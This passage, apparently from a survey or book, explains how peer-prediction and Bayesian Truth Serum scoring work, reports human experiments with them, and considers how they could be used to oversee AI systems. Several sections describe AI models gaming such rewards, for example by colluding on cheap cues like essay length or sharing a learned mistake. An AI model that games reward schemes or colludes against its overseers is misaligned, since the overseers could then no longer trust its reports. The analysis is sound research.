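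The payments came from a generalised version of the scheme for product raters, with four settings. In the first two, giving the same answer every time paid more than answering honestly. In the third, everyone giving the same answer was no longer an equilibrium, and in the fourth, it paid very little.

| Setting | Pay if all are honest | Pay if all give the same answer | Games that settled on one answer | Games that settled on honesty |
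|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.91 | $1.50 (M&M's) or $1.20 (gummy bears) | about 46% on M&M's | about 5% |
| 2 | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% on gummy bears | under 4% |
| 3 | $0.90 | $0.80 | none (not an equilibrium) | none |
| 4 | $0.50 | $0.15 | under 2% | none |

In the second setting, where both fixed answers paid the same, the players used the odds to coordinate. Gummy bears were slightly more common overall, at 55%, and some players later explained that they had settled on gummy bears for that reason. In the third setting, a group could still do well if three players always gave one answer and the fourth always gave the other, but fewer than 5% of games reached this pattern. More than half of the players in that setting used a strategy close to answering at random.

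A fifth group played alone for a flat $0.90 per round, and two thirds of them told the truth in every round, compared with 20% of players in the third setting and 16% in the fourth.

Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction can do harm when honesty takes no more effort than gaming the payments. Telling the truth took no effort in their game, so the payments could do little good. They also note that playing many rounds with the same group creates opportunities that a single round would not. They did not test the score that subtracts an expert's first prediction. Their fourth setting comes closest to it, since honesty paid more than three times as much as a fixed answer. The players avoided the fixed answers but did not become honest, so removing a bad equilibrium was not enough to lead people to the good one. An AI system in training resembles the four groups on variable pay more than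 the group on flat pay, because training searches for answers that earn more reward.

### Cheap cues and collusion

Respondents can also coordinate on something that varies from question to question. Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, gives the example of participants who agree to answer with the first letter of the question, without reading the rest. Suppose two models grade essays as good or bad, and each earns 0.19 when their honest grades agree 80% of the time. If both instead call an essay good whenever it is longer than average, they always agree. An expert who doesn't see the essays then goes from 50% to certainty about one model's grade after seeing the other's, and each model earns ln 2, or 0.69. The data processing inequality does not rule this out, since length is not a garbled version of the models' judgement.

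An expert who reads the essays and has learned the habit will predict the target's grade from the length before seeing the source's answer. That answer then adds nothing to the prediction, so the source earns zero. This is the strongest argument for giving the expert everything that a respondent could use as an easy cue. But the expert has to recognise the cue, and a weak expert may miss one that stronger models share.

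Another repair checks some of the answers against ground truth. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth: Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse* (2016) describes a proposal for classrooms in which students grade one another. The students are arranged in a tree. The teacher scores those at the top against trusted grades, and peer prediction scores each lower layer against the layer above. If the reward at the top is strong enough, honest grading is the only equilibrium. To apply this to AI systems, the overseer would need some questions it can answer reliably, and the models would have to be unable to tell those questions from the rest.

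A group of respondents can gain by colluding even when everyone else is honest. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) has an example with 100 respondents, each of whom sees a "high" or a "low" signal. A respondent who sees "high" expects 80% of the others to have seen "high" too, while one who sees "low" expects 40% of them to have seen "high". The scheme compares each report with all the others, using a form of the Brier score in which higher is better. If 40 respondents agree to report "high" whatever they see, their average pay rises from 0.63 to 0.68. With these numbers, a pact of fewer than 28 would lower its members' average pay, because too many of the reports they are compared with would be honest.

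To counter collusion, Miller and colleagues suggest choosing the reference rater at random after the reports are in, and calling in an outside expert when ratings look suspicious. Random choice works against small groups of people who have to find one another, but it works less well against copies of one model, because a single training update can change the behaviour of all of them. Qiu and colleagues prove their results only for a model that lies on its own, and leave collusion as an open problem.

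### Scoring answers across many questions

With a batch of similar questions, the overseer can estimate how two respondents' reports are related from their answers, without the expert. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) developed a scheme that does this, called correlated agreement. For yes-or-no questions, the score is how often two respondents match on the same question, minus how often one respondent's answer to one question matches the other's answer to a different question. In the example, honest models match 80% of the time on the same question and 50% on different ones, so they score 0.30. Two models that always answer "yes" match 100% of the time on both, so they score zero. When there are more than two options, a "match" means any pair of answers that occur together more often than they would by chance.

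The overseer has to know which pairs those are. Kong notes that if the overseer has to learn this from the answers, the guarantee is only approximate for any finite number of questions. Her determinant score avoids this problem. The overseer splits a set of yes-or-no questions into two halves. In each half, it counts how often both respondents say "yes" (*a*), only the first does (*b*), only the second does (*c*), and neither does (*d*). It then calculates *ad* − *bc*, the determinant of the table of counts, for each half and multiplies the two results. In Kong's illustration with 11 questions, the halves give −6 and −4, so the score is 24. The score is positive even though the respondents usually disagree, because their answers still predict each other.

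Average pay is proportional to the squared determinant of the table of probabilities. The two models in the example both say "yes" 40% of the time, both say "no" 40% of the time, and disagree in each direction 10% of the time, so

*U* = [0.4, 0.1; 0.1, 0.4], and det *U* = 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15.

If one model garbles its answers by a fixed rule, the table *U* becomes *TU*, where *T* lists the probability of each report given each signal, and det(*TU*) = det *T* × det *U*. The determinant of *T* lies between −1 and 1, and equals −1 or 1 only if the model reports honestly or consistently relabels its answers. Reversing a random quarter of the answers gives det *T* = 0.5, which cuts the average pay to a quarter because pay scales with the square of the determinant. Always answering "yes" gives zero. Garbling therefore can't raise the average pay, so the score satisfies a form of the data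 processing inequality.

The argument works whatever the other respondent does, so honesty is a best choice even among dishonest peers. Kong calls this "dominantly truthful". It is close to the guarantee that the log score gives a weather forecaster, except that every report earns zero on average if the peer's answers carry no information. Respondents also don't need a common prior. Kong proves that when at least three respondents give informative answers and their mistakes are independent given the truth, those whose answers track the truth more closely earn more on average, but this ranking can fail if models share mistakes.

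Each batch needs at least twice as many questions as answer options, so at least four for yes-or-no questions. With only four, the reward is very noisy. In the example, two honest models average 0.09 per batch, but the reward is zero in about 88% of batches.

Kong (2026), in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality*, shows that some of these restrictions are unavoidable. The results cover schemes that work without prior knowledge of the probabilities, pay zero on average for unrelated answers and never reward garbling. Any such scheme needs at least twice as many questions as answer options. If one respondent gives one to five stars and the other says yes or no, the respondent giving stars must earn zero on average, however many questions the batch contains.

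The determinant score can also miss information when there are three or more options. Suppose two reviewers choose between "good", "bad" and "unsure", each a third of the time. When one says "good", the other says "good" half the time, "unsure" a third of the time and "bad" a sixth of the time, and the same holds with "good" and "bad" exchanged. When one says "unsure", the other is equally likely to give any of the three answers. Their answers have a mutual information of 0.06, but the determinant is zero. The score also needs at least twice as many tasks as options, so it can't be used for free-text answers, where the possible reports are practically unlimited, unless the overseer first sorts them into a few categories.

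All these schemes also assume that the questions resemble one another and that each respondent treats them alike. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) points out that this fails on map platforms, which collect facts about very different places. Schoenebeck and Yu describe a reviewer who likes a paper on an unpopular topic. She knows that a scheme that learned from papers on all topics will overestimate how much her peers will like this one. An expert who reads the paper can take the topic into account, which is an advantage of asking about one question at a time.

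### Knowledge that only one respondent holds

No version of peer prediction can reward information that has no bearing on the peers' answers. Suppose a source knows *X*, which is related to the target's answer *Y*, and a fact *F* that is unrelated to *Y* even given *X*. Then the mutual information I(*X*, *F*; *Y*) equals I(*X*; *Y*), so adding *F* to the report does not increase the reward, however important *F* is to the overseer.

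The tampered camera is an extreme case. If one model has noticed the photograph over the lens and all its peers report a diamond, an expert who knows the peers will predict "diamond" with near certainty from the start. The model that reports the theft earns zero if the expert's prediction does not change, and loses 0.68 if the report leads the expert to lower the probability of "diamond" from 99% to 50%.

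Qiu and colleagues reply that, in principle, a better-informed source can teach the expert to predict any less-informed target, since someone who gets a tricky problem right can often guess where others will go wrong. A less-informed source can't do the same for a better-informed target. Kong and Schoenebeck's scheme for dealing with cues that take little effort to obtain relies on a similar assumption, that more sophisticated respondents know the beliefs of less sophisticated ones.

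How much this helps depends on what the source can put in its report. Suppose models judge whether research plans are sound. Each plan gives a first impression, which is favourable half the time and right for 90% of plans. A peer's answer matches the first impression 80% of the time. The source has examined the plan closely and knows both whether it is sound and what first impression it gives. The table shows the source's average reward when the expert knows how to read each kind of report. The last column assumes that a quarter of the peers have also found out the truth and report it.

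| What the source reports | No peer knows the truth | A quarter of peers know it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the truth | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Only the first impression | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Both, with an explanation | 0.19 | 0.25 |

If the source can answer only "sound" or "unsound", it earns a higher reward by reporting the first impression than by reporting the truth. This is the same problem as the human simulator, with the peers in place of the overseer. Honesty is not an equilibrium, because even when the expert expects the truth, a source that switches to the first impression raises its reward from 0.12 to 0.18. With only these two answers available, the truth would earn more only if more than three eighths of the peers knew it.

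A source that can explain itself does better, as Qiu and colleagues suggest. It can write that the plan looks sound but has a hidden flaw that most readers will miss. When no peer knows about the flaw, however, all of the 0.19 comes from describing how the plan looks, and mentioning the flaw adds nothing. A well-informed model that can explain itself therefore need not lose by telling the truth, but it gains only when some of its peers know the truth too. In the example, mentioning the flaw is worth 0.02 if a quarter of the peers know about it. Peer prediction can thus reward a model for reporting what a minority of its peers also know, but gives it almost no reason to report what it alone has discovered.

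Miller and colleagues describe the same problem on review panels that mix disciplines. An economist who has a sense of what the computer scientists will think may adjust her own rating to reflect this, because the scheme gives her no other way to report it. They suggest asking her to rate the proposal separately from the point of view of each discipline, so that she can give her own judgement in one answer and what she expects her colleagues to think in another.

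## The Bayesian Truth Serum: paying for answers more common than predicted

In 2004 Drazen Prelec, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published a scheme called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each respondent gives her own answer and predicts how the others will answer. The scheme rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted. It doesn't need an outcome, a history of past answers or an expert, because the respondents' own predictions supply the baseline.

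### How the scoring works

Each respondent chooses one answer and submits a prediction report, which states the percentage of respondents she expects to choose each answer. Let *x*ₖ be the share who actually choose answer *k*, and let *y*ₖ be the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, which the overseer finds by averaging the logarithms of the predictions and converting back. A respondent who chooses *k* earns an information score of

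ln(*x*ₖ / *y*ₖ).

Suppose 30% of a group answer "yes" when the average prediction was 20%, and 70% answer "no" when the average prediction was 80%. Each person who said "yes" earns ln(0.3/0.2), or +0.41, and each person who said "no" earns ln(0.7/0.8), or −0.13. The minority earn more here because their answer was more common than predicted. If only 10% had said "yes", they would each have earned −0.69.

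The predictions earn a score of their own. A respondent who predicted a share *p*ₖ for each answer receives

Σₖ *x*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ / *x*ₖ),

which is the log score with the group's answers in place of an outcome. Its highest value is zero, for a respondent who predicted exactly 30% "yes". One who predicted 20% loses 0.03, and one who predicted 5% loses 0.32. As with the weather forecaster, her best prediction is the one she believes.

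A respondent's total is her information score plus her prediction score, and the overseer can give the prediction score more or less weight. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) points out that with equal weights, the totals of all respondents add up to zero whatever they report, so the scheme only moves money from some respondents to others. The group therefore can't raise its combined pay by agreeing on a fixed answer, as players did in Gao and colleagues' candy game, but it can't do so by being honest either.

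### Why a truthful respondent expects her answer to beat the predictions

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) explains the idea with a survey that asks people whether they have ever exaggerated the deductions on a tax return. Respondents treat their own conduct as slight evidence of how common the practice is, so those who have exaggerated predict a higher rate than those who haven't. Because respondents know that people who answer differently will also predict differently, they expect the average prediction to understate how common their own answer is.

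There is good evidence that people infer others' views from their own in this way. In a 1977 experiment, students who agreed to walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Repent" gave higher estimates of how many others would agree than students who refused. Psychologists first called this a "false consensus" and treated it as a bias. The psychologist Robyn Dawes later argued that it can be a rational inference from a sample of one, and the Bayesian Truth Serum relies on his interpretation.

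For example, suppose everyone initially thinks it equally likely that 40% or 10% of people have exaggerated. Someone who has exaggerated then gives the higher figure an 80% chance and predicts that 34% will say "yes". Someone who hasn't exaggerated gives it a 40% chance and predicts 22%. If everyone is honest and the group is large, the information scores are as follows.

| True share who exaggerated | Average prediction for "yes" | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" |
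|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 26% | +0.42 | −0.20 |
| 10% | 23% | −0.83 | +0.16 |

A person who has exaggerated expects a score of 0.8 × 0.42 − 0.2 × 0.83, or 0.17, for answering "yes" and −0.12 for "no". A person who hasn't exaggerated expects 0.02 for answering "no" and −0.33 for "yes". Both expect to score higher by answering honestly, although both think most people will say "no". A reward for agreeing with the majority would have led the first person to lie.

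The general argument uses Bayes' rule once and the log score once. Let *w* be the true distribution of answers, so that a share *w*ₖ of people honestly hold answer *k*, and suppose everyone else is honest. A peer whose own answer is *j* predicts a share P(*k* | *j*) for answer *k*. In a large group the actual share is *w*ₖ, and peers of each kind *j* make up a share *w*ⱼ of the predictions. The information score for answer *k* is therefore

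Σⱼ *w*ⱼ ln[ *w*ₖ / P(*k* | *j*) ].

By Bayes' rule, the fraction inside the logarithm equals P(*w* | *j*, *k*) / P(*w* | *j*). The numerator is the probability someone would give to the true distribution after seeing both *j* and *k*, and the denominator is the probability they would give after seeing only *j*. An answer's score is its information gain about the state of opinion, averaged over what the peers already know. In the tax example, when 40% of people have exaggerated, a peer who hasn't would raise the probability of that figure from 40% to 73% on learning that one other person has, a gain of 0.60. A peer who has exaggerated would go from 80% to 94%, a gain of 0.16. The average gain, weighted by the 60% of peers who haven't exaggerated and the 40% who have, is 0.42, the score in the table.

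The rest follows from the log score. Consider a respondent whose real answer is *t*, and fix any peer with answer *j*. If she knew the peer's answer, her belief about *w* would be P(*w* | *j*, *t*). The answer *k* she reports determines which forecast P(*w* | *j*, *k*) is scored, and her expected log score is highest for the forecast she believes. She therefore reports *t*. The incentive is strict as long as people with different answers hold different beliefs about the distribution.

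### What happens when the assumptions fail

This argument relies on a common prior because it treats the peers' predictions as what the respondent would believe in their place. Suppose a tax accountant has never exaggerated her own deductions but knows from her work that the practice is widespread. She starts by giving the 40% figure a 95% chance, while everyone else starts at 50%. Her honest "no" has an expected score of −0.17, and a false "yes" has an expected score of +0.33. Anyone with a clean record who starts above about 71% does better by lying. An AI system that knows more than its peers about how common an answer will be is in the same position.

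The group must also be large. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example with three respondents, each of whom receives a "high" or "low" signal. There is a 70% chance that 80% of signals are high and a 30% chance that only 10% are. A respondent with a high signal expects 76% of others to have one too. If the other two are honest, her expected score is −0.45 for reporting "high" and +0.30 for reporting "low". This happens because the finite version of the scheme calculates the share of "high" answers from the one remaining person, with a correction to avoid zeros, so the share can only be one third or two thirds. Either way it is below the prediction, which makes "high" look surprisingly rare. In a very large group, her expected score would be 0.19 for reporting "high" and −0.24 for reporting "low".

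This example contradicts Weaver and Prelec's claim, made in a footnote, that honesty is optimal on average even in very small groups. The number of respondents needed depends on their prior beliefs, but the scheme was meant to work without the overseer knowing those beliefs.

The third assumption is that, given the true distribution of answers, each person's evidence is an independent draw from it. This fails when a football crowd, 90% of them home supporters, is asked whether the referee was unfair to their own team, because a supporter's chance of believing "yes" depends on which team he supports as well as on the overall share of "yes" answers. Suppose the referee is equally likely to have favoured either side, and each supporter judges correctly 80% of the time. A visiting supporter who thinks his team was treated unfairly will infer that the referee favoured the home side, so he will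 expect most others to answer "no", and more of them to do so than the average prediction suggests. His expected score is −0.29 if he answers honestly and +0.12 if he answers "no".

Weaver and Prelec themselves doubt that any real survey meets all the conditions. For example, the theorem implies that people who give the same answer will make the same predictions, but in practice their predictions vary considerably. Weaver and Prelec treat the scheme's usefulness as a question for experiments.

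Even when every assumption holds, the scheme rewards sincere belief, whether or not the belief is correct. Suppose 90% of a group of models share a mistake they learned from the same training text, and the group predicted that 85% would give the mistaken answer. That answer scores +0.06 and the correct one −0.41. The theorem guarantees only honest reporting, so an overseer who wants the truth needs another step. One option is to use the same comparison of actual and predicted shares to choose an answer instead of to reward respondents.

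### Robust BTS for small groups

Witkowski and Parkes designed a version, Robust BTS, that makes honesty an equilibrium for any group of three or more. It takes the same two reports but works only for yes-or-no questions. To score one respondent, the overseer picks a second whose prediction report serves as a starting point and a third whose answer serves as the outcome. Let *y* be the second respondent's predicted share of "yes", and let *δ* be the smaller of *y* and 1 − *y*. The overseer constructs a forecast on the first respondent's behalf:

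*y*′ = *y* + *δ* if she answered "yes", and *y*′ = *y* − *δ* if she answered "no".

Her total is *R*(*y*′) + *R*(*p*), where *p* is her own prediction and *R* is a form of the Brier score. *R*(*q*) equals 2*q* − *q*² if the third respondent said "yes" and 1 − *q*² if he said "no".

In the three-person example, suppose the first respondent has a high signal, and the second has a low signal and predicts 34% "high". If the first respondent answers "high", this prediction becomes a forecast of 68%, and if she answers "low", it becomes zero. If she knew both signals, she would believe 66%, so "high" gives her the better forecast. If the second respondent instead predicts 76%, the first respondent's forecast is 100% if she answers "high" and 53% if she answers "low". Her belief knowing both signals would then be 79.5%, which is closer to 100%. Averaged over both cases, her forecast scores 0.79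 when she is honest and 0.66 when she lies.

The proof depends on the Brier score because, unlike the log score, it always favours the forecast closest to the respondent's belief. Robust BTS also keeps every total between 0 and 2, while the original score can be infinitely negative for someone who predicts 0% or 100%. But Robust BTS no longer compares an answer's actual frequency with its predicted frequency, so it gives no extra reward for an answer that proves more common than predicted. The guarantee still requires a common prior.

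### The Peer Truth Serum, which needs no predictions

Predicting the share of every answer can take more effort than answering. Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017), in *Peer Truth Serum*, drop the prediction reports and use a public distribution of answers, *R*, as the baseline. It might be a running tally of earlier product ratings that everyone can see. A respondent who answers *x* is compared with one randomly chosen peer and earns

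*C* / *R*(*x*) if the peer also answered *x*, and nothing otherwise,

where *C* is a constant. Matching on a rare answer pays more, and by exactly enough that someone who knows only the public tally expects *C* from every answer. Subtracting *C* from each payment brings the expected reward for uninformed guessing to zero.

Suppose 80% of ratings so far are "good" and 20% are "bad", and *C* is 1. A match on "good" pays 1.25 and a match on "bad" pays 5. A buyer with a faulty product raises her estimate of the share of dissatisfied buyers from 20% to 30%. She expects 0.3 × 5 = 1.50 from reporting "bad" and 0.7 × 1.25 = 0.88 from reporting "good", so she reports the fault even though she thinks most buyers are satisfied. A satisfied buyer, who estimates that 82.5% of buyers are satisfied, expects 1.03 from "good" and 0.88 from "bad", so she reports "good".

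Honesty requires what Faltings and colleagues call the self-predicting condition. After seeing *o*, a respondent must raise her probability for *o* by a larger factor than for any other answer:

P(*o* | *o*) / P(*o*) > P(*x* | *o*) / P(*x*) for every other answer *x*.

Respondents may otherwise learn from their evidence in different ways, so the scheme is less restrictive than the original, but they still need a common prior close to the public tally. In the example, honesty is best for both kinds of buyer as long as the tally is between 17.5% and 30% "bad".

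Suppose instead that the tally still shows 20% after a factory fault that everyone has heard about, and that even satisfied buyers now expect 40% of others to be dissatisfied. A satisfied buyer would earn 2.00 on average by reporting "bad" and 0.75 by reporting "good". Faltings and colleagues call such a lie "helpful", because it moves the tally towards what buyers believe. They prove that if those beliefs are nearer the truth than the tally is, the tally converges on the true distribution and honesty becomes the best choice again. Until then, respondents may all give the same under-reported answer without looking at the product. An overseer who wants to know about one product, rather than the long-run average, learns nothing from those reports.

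Buyers can also earn much more by agreeing on a fixed answer. If they all report "bad" while the tally for "bad" is still 20%, each earns 5, compared with an average of 1.13 for honest buyers. The payment falls as the tally rises, but an overseer who never updated the tally would keep paying 5.

### Tests with invented names

Weaver and Prelec tested the original scheme by asking people which names and terms they recognised, when a third of the items did not exist. This let them measure false claims of recognition, whether these came from vanity, carelessness or greed. In the first experiment, 133 people at two universities judged 72 items. One group heard that "BTS scoring" rewards honesty, that an MIT professor had recently invented it and that the journal *Science* had published it. The top-scoring third would receive $25. The comparison group was asked to be honest, and a random third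 received $25. Half of each group also earned ten cents for every item they claimed to recognise.

In the second experiment, 117 students took a similar survey online and saw their payment after each item. The truth serum group received 1.5 times their information score in dollars. Their instructions said that "people who tell the truth score higher overall" but did not explain the formula. The comparison group received a flat 25 cents per item. The bonus for claiming to recognise an item was a further 25 cents.

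| Incentive | Invented items "recognised", first experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 24% |
| Bonus for recognising items | 42% | 55% |
| Truth serum | 14% | 13% |
| Both | 14% | 16% |

Under the truth serum, people still recognised about as many real items as the comparison group (58%), so they were not just saying "no" to everything. The truth serum also did better than an oath in another experiment. People who had signed a promise to tell the truth claimed to recognise 52% of invented items when paid for recognising them, compared with 21% under the truth serum.

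The payments hardly changed some false answers, because people believed them. In the second experiment, 54% of those paid by the truth serum said they recognised the invented grammatical term "interjunction", and 43% said they recognised a third *Sister Act* film that was never made. Both resemble something real.

The incentive in the first experiment also depended heavily on the other respondents. In the two groups paid by the truth serum, claiming to know an invented item would have earned an average of −0.99 or −0.93. Weaver and Prelec also calculated scores for the group that received only the bonus for recognising items and had heard nothing about the truth serum. In that group, a false claim would have earned +0.23 and an honest denial +0.08, because people exaggerated more than they expected one another to, which made the lie more common than predicted.

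### Payments or the promise of a lie detector

In most of these tests, respondents knew that someone claimed to be scoring their honesty, which alone could have changed their answers. Another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments suggests that it did. They asked people to vote on whether everyone in the study should give $4 to a US arts agency. 44% voted in favour when the money was real and 76% when it was hypothetical. Adding the truth serum to the hypothetical vote lowered this to 47%, even though votes in favour were more common than predicted in that group and scored +0.35, while votes against scored −0.10. Participants had seen no scores before they voted, so the promise of a truth score must have changed their votes, rather than experience of the scoring.

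Frank, Cebrian and colleagues ran much larger tests on Mechanical Turk for *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (2017). They told participants that MIT researchers had developed "an algorithm for detecting truth telling and information", and offered a bonus to the top-scoring third without explaining how the score worked. In one test, 3,854 people tossed a coin five times in private and earned a cent for each head they reported. Honest reports would average 50% tails, but tails made up 43% of reports in the comparison group and 47% under the truth serum.

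A coin toss is a strange test of the scheme, however, because everyone knows that a fair coin lands heads half the time, so a person's own toss is no evidence about other people's. If everyone were honest and predicted 50%, both answers would score about zero, and the extra cent would favour reporting heads. Frank and colleagues accept that the threat of an honesty-measuring algorithm may explain the improvement in the tests where participants couldn't see the scores.

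They also tried showing the current score next to each possible answer. With dice, where higher rolls paid more, reports came somewhat closer to an honest pattern than under the threat alone, but the difference could be due to chance. In a third test, people named their own price for completing a quiz, from ten cents to a dollar. Showing the scores produced a new cluster of people asking for 80 cents. Frank and colleagues interpret this cluster as a group whose real price had been hidden before. It is just as possible that people picked 80 cents because its score was high, since anyone who can see the scores can choose the best-paid answer, whatever her own opinion.

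Tests on sensitive questions have given conflicting results. In 2012 Prelec and two colleagues published an anonymous survey of 2,155 academic psychologists about ten questionable research practices. One group read that a charity of their choice would receive more if they answered truthfully, as measured by a scoring method published in *Science*. They were also given a link to the article. In that group 35.0% admitted to having presented an unexpected finding as though they had predicted it, compared with 27.0% of the others. The figures for stopping data collection early after getting the desired result were 22.5% and 15.6%. For falsifying data they were 1.7% and 0.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. The design could not separate the effect of the payment from that of the request for honesty.

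Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, found the opposite in a preregistered online experiment with 877 people. They expected the truth serum to make people agree more often with socially undesirable statements about themselves, but it made them agree less often. Paying some participants a first bonus halfway through, to show that the money was real, did not help. Neville and Williams note that an earlier preregistered study had also failed to reproduce an effect of the scheme. Perhaps being told about truth-scoring made people more guarded. Or perhaps more admissions don't always mean more honesty, but that would weaken the evidence from the survey of psychologists too.

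One small experiment comes closer to testing the payments alone. Weaver and Prelec told 27 people only that their earnings would depend on their own answers and those of earlier participants. They didn't mention truth or ask for predictions, and they used the final scores from the second experiment as fixed payments. Over the whole survey, these people claimed to recognise 19% of the invented items, compared with 13% in the group told about truth scores. But the rate fell as they learned from the payments that false claims lost money. In the last quarter of the survey it was lower than in either that group or the second experiment's flat-rate group, though only the difference from the flat-rate group was statistically significant. A language model trained on the same score, as in Mytsyk and colleagues' work, also has to learn from the scores it receives. But its own answers change those scores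 as it trains, whereas the 27 participants learned from scores already set by a mostly honest group.

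## Choosing the surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the same two reports as the Bayesian Truth Serum, each person's answer and their prediction of others' answers, to look for the correct answer rather than to reward sincere ones. The overseer averages the predictions and picks the surprisingly popular answer, which is the one whose actual share most exceeds its predicted share.

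The rule doesn't pay respondents, and *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) notes that it assumes nobody answers strategically. Someone who wants a particular answer to win could deliberately underpredict the share of respondents who will choose it. Prelec and colleagues suggest paying respondents with the Bayesian Truth Serum where this is a risk.

### Two state capitals

Prelec and colleagues asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because it is a large, famous city in the state, but the capital is Harrisburg. Most people also said, correctly, that Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. An overseer who knew no geography could not have used the votes to tell which majority was right. Confidence didn't help either, because the people who answered yes and the people who answered no were about equally sure.

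People who thought Philadelphia was the capital expected almost everyone to agree with them, while those who said no expected to be in the minority. The average predicted share of "yes" votes was therefore very high. The actual share was lower, which made "no" the surprisingly popular answer. For Columbia, more people said yes than the group had predicted.

A simple model shows why votes and confidence aren't enough. Suppose people initially give Philadelphia a 7 in 12 chance of being the capital. They know that 95% of people would vote yes if it were the capital and 67% would if it weren't. They give Columbia a 1 in 3 chance, and know that 67% would vote yes if it were the capital and 17% would if it weren't. Each person's only private evidence is the clue that decides her vote. The table shows the results if everyone reasons correctly from that clue.

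| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | No | Yes |
| Share who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Yes share predicted by yes voters | 86% | 50% |
| Yes share predicted by no voters | 71% | 25% |
| Average predicted yes share | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The two questions have identical votes and confidence levels but opposite correct answers, so any rule that uses only votes and confidence must get one of them wrong. Prelec and colleagues prove more generally that, for any votes and confidence levels an overseer sees, each possible answer is correct under some set of initial beliefs.

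### Why the correct answer beats its prediction

Let *h* be the share of people who vote for the correct answer, and let *l* be the share who would have voted for it if it had been wrong. People vote for an answer when their evidence favours it, and such evidence is more common when the answer is correct, so *h* is larger than *l*. In the Philadelphia model, 33% vote "no" when "no" is correct, and 5% would still vote "no" if it were wrong.

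Respondents know both shares but not which one applies. A respondent who gives the correct answer a probability *p* therefore predicts

*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *l* = *h* − (1 − *p*)(*h* − *l*).

Her prediction is below *h* unless she is certain of the correct answer, so the average prediction is also below *h*, while the actual share in a large group is *h*. In the model, the average prediction for "no" is 19% and the actual share is 33%. Nobody has to be sure of the answer, since even the no voters are only 83% confident. McCoy (2018), in *Extracting more wisdom from the crowd*, adds that the argument also works in the opposite case. If Philadelphia were the capital, the share voting "yes" would exceed the average prediction and "yes" would win.

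The proof assumes a very large group with a common prior. Everyone must know how the vote would split under each possible correct answer, and their private signals must be independent given the correct answer. Small departures from these assumptions do little harm. If people predict only the split they consider more likely, those who vote correctly predict it accurately and the others predict too low a share for the correct answer, so it still gets more votes than predicted on average. People who find the prediction too hard and guess 50% pull the result towards the majority's choice. If the evidence itself is misleading, the rule selects the answer that best fits it, which may be false.

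With more than two possible answers, several can beat their predictions at once, and the one with the largest excess need not be correct. Prelec and colleagues then compare the predictions of people who gave different answers. If *x*ₖ is the share who chose answer *k*, and P(*i* | *k*) is the share that these people predict for answer *i*, the overseer picks the answer with the highest value of

*x*ₖ × Σᵢ P(*i* | *k*) / P(*k* | *i*).

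In the Philadelphia model, this gives 2.0 for "no" and 0.8 for "yes". These scores have the same ratio as the probabilities that "no" and "yes" voters give to the truth, 83% and 33%. In general, the formula picks the answer of the group that gives the truth the highest probability, so it fails if that group votes for something else. Suppose A is correct and its supporters give it a 40% chance, while supporters of B give A a 45% chance and B a 55% chance. The formula then picks B. According to *Identifying Wisdom (of the Crowd)* (2021), Prelec and McCoy later extended the method to any number of answers and kinds of evidence.

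### Results with people

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 two-way judgements, and it made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 judgements for which they also measured confidence, it made 36% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence.

The rule's advantage over the majority depended on the questions. It made 48% fewer errors on state capitals, where every question named the state's most populous city, as the Philadelphia question did. On 80 general knowledge questions, it made only 14% fewer errors. Respondents predicted splits between 40% and 60% on most of those questions, so the rule could rarely overturn the majority.

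In the art test, the surprisingly popular rule made a different kind of correction. Twenty art professionals and 20 students judged whether each of 90 modern works was worth more than $30,000. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional said yes 30% of the time, but the professionals' majority vote was yes only 10% of the time. They all knew that expensive works are rare, so each leaned towards a low price, and the vote counted this shared knowledge once for every voter. The rule corrected for this repetition by lowering the share of votes needed for a verdict of "expensive" from 50% to about 25%.

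Sports forecasts have been a harder test. Lee, Danileiko and Vi (2018), in *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*, applied the rule to the 256 games of an American football season, using predictions from people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable. Their corrigendum, which corrected a coding error, reported that the rule had picked 170 winners. That was better than 69 of 94 media experts but slightly worse than choosing the participants' most common pick.

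*Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) reports three preregistered tests. The table shows the share of outcomes each method predicted correctly.

| Who predicted | Events | Majority | Weighted by confidence | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 216 football games | 53.9% | 55.6% | 51.4% |
| Top scorers on a football quiz | same games | 59.0% | 59.7% | 60.2% |
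| Online workers | 110 US election races | 79.1% | 79.6% | 80.0% |
| Workers who called themselves extremely knowledgeable | same races | 77.3% | 76.4% | 71.8% |
| Workers with a perfect score on a politics quiz | same races | 79.6% | 80.0% | 82.7% |
| Mostly basketball and betting enthusiasts | 465 basketball games | 65.9% | 65.5% | 67.3% |

The rule did best in each group with demonstrated knowledge, but by small margins. Among the football experts, it beat the majority by two and a half games, counting a tie as half. Statistical forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight were more accurate than any of these methods in all three tests. Small studies are likely to miss a real advantage. When Prelec and colleagues simulated ideal respondents, the rule's lead over the majority was statistically significant in only 39% of studies with 50 questions and 30 respondents.

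### When there is an informed minority to find

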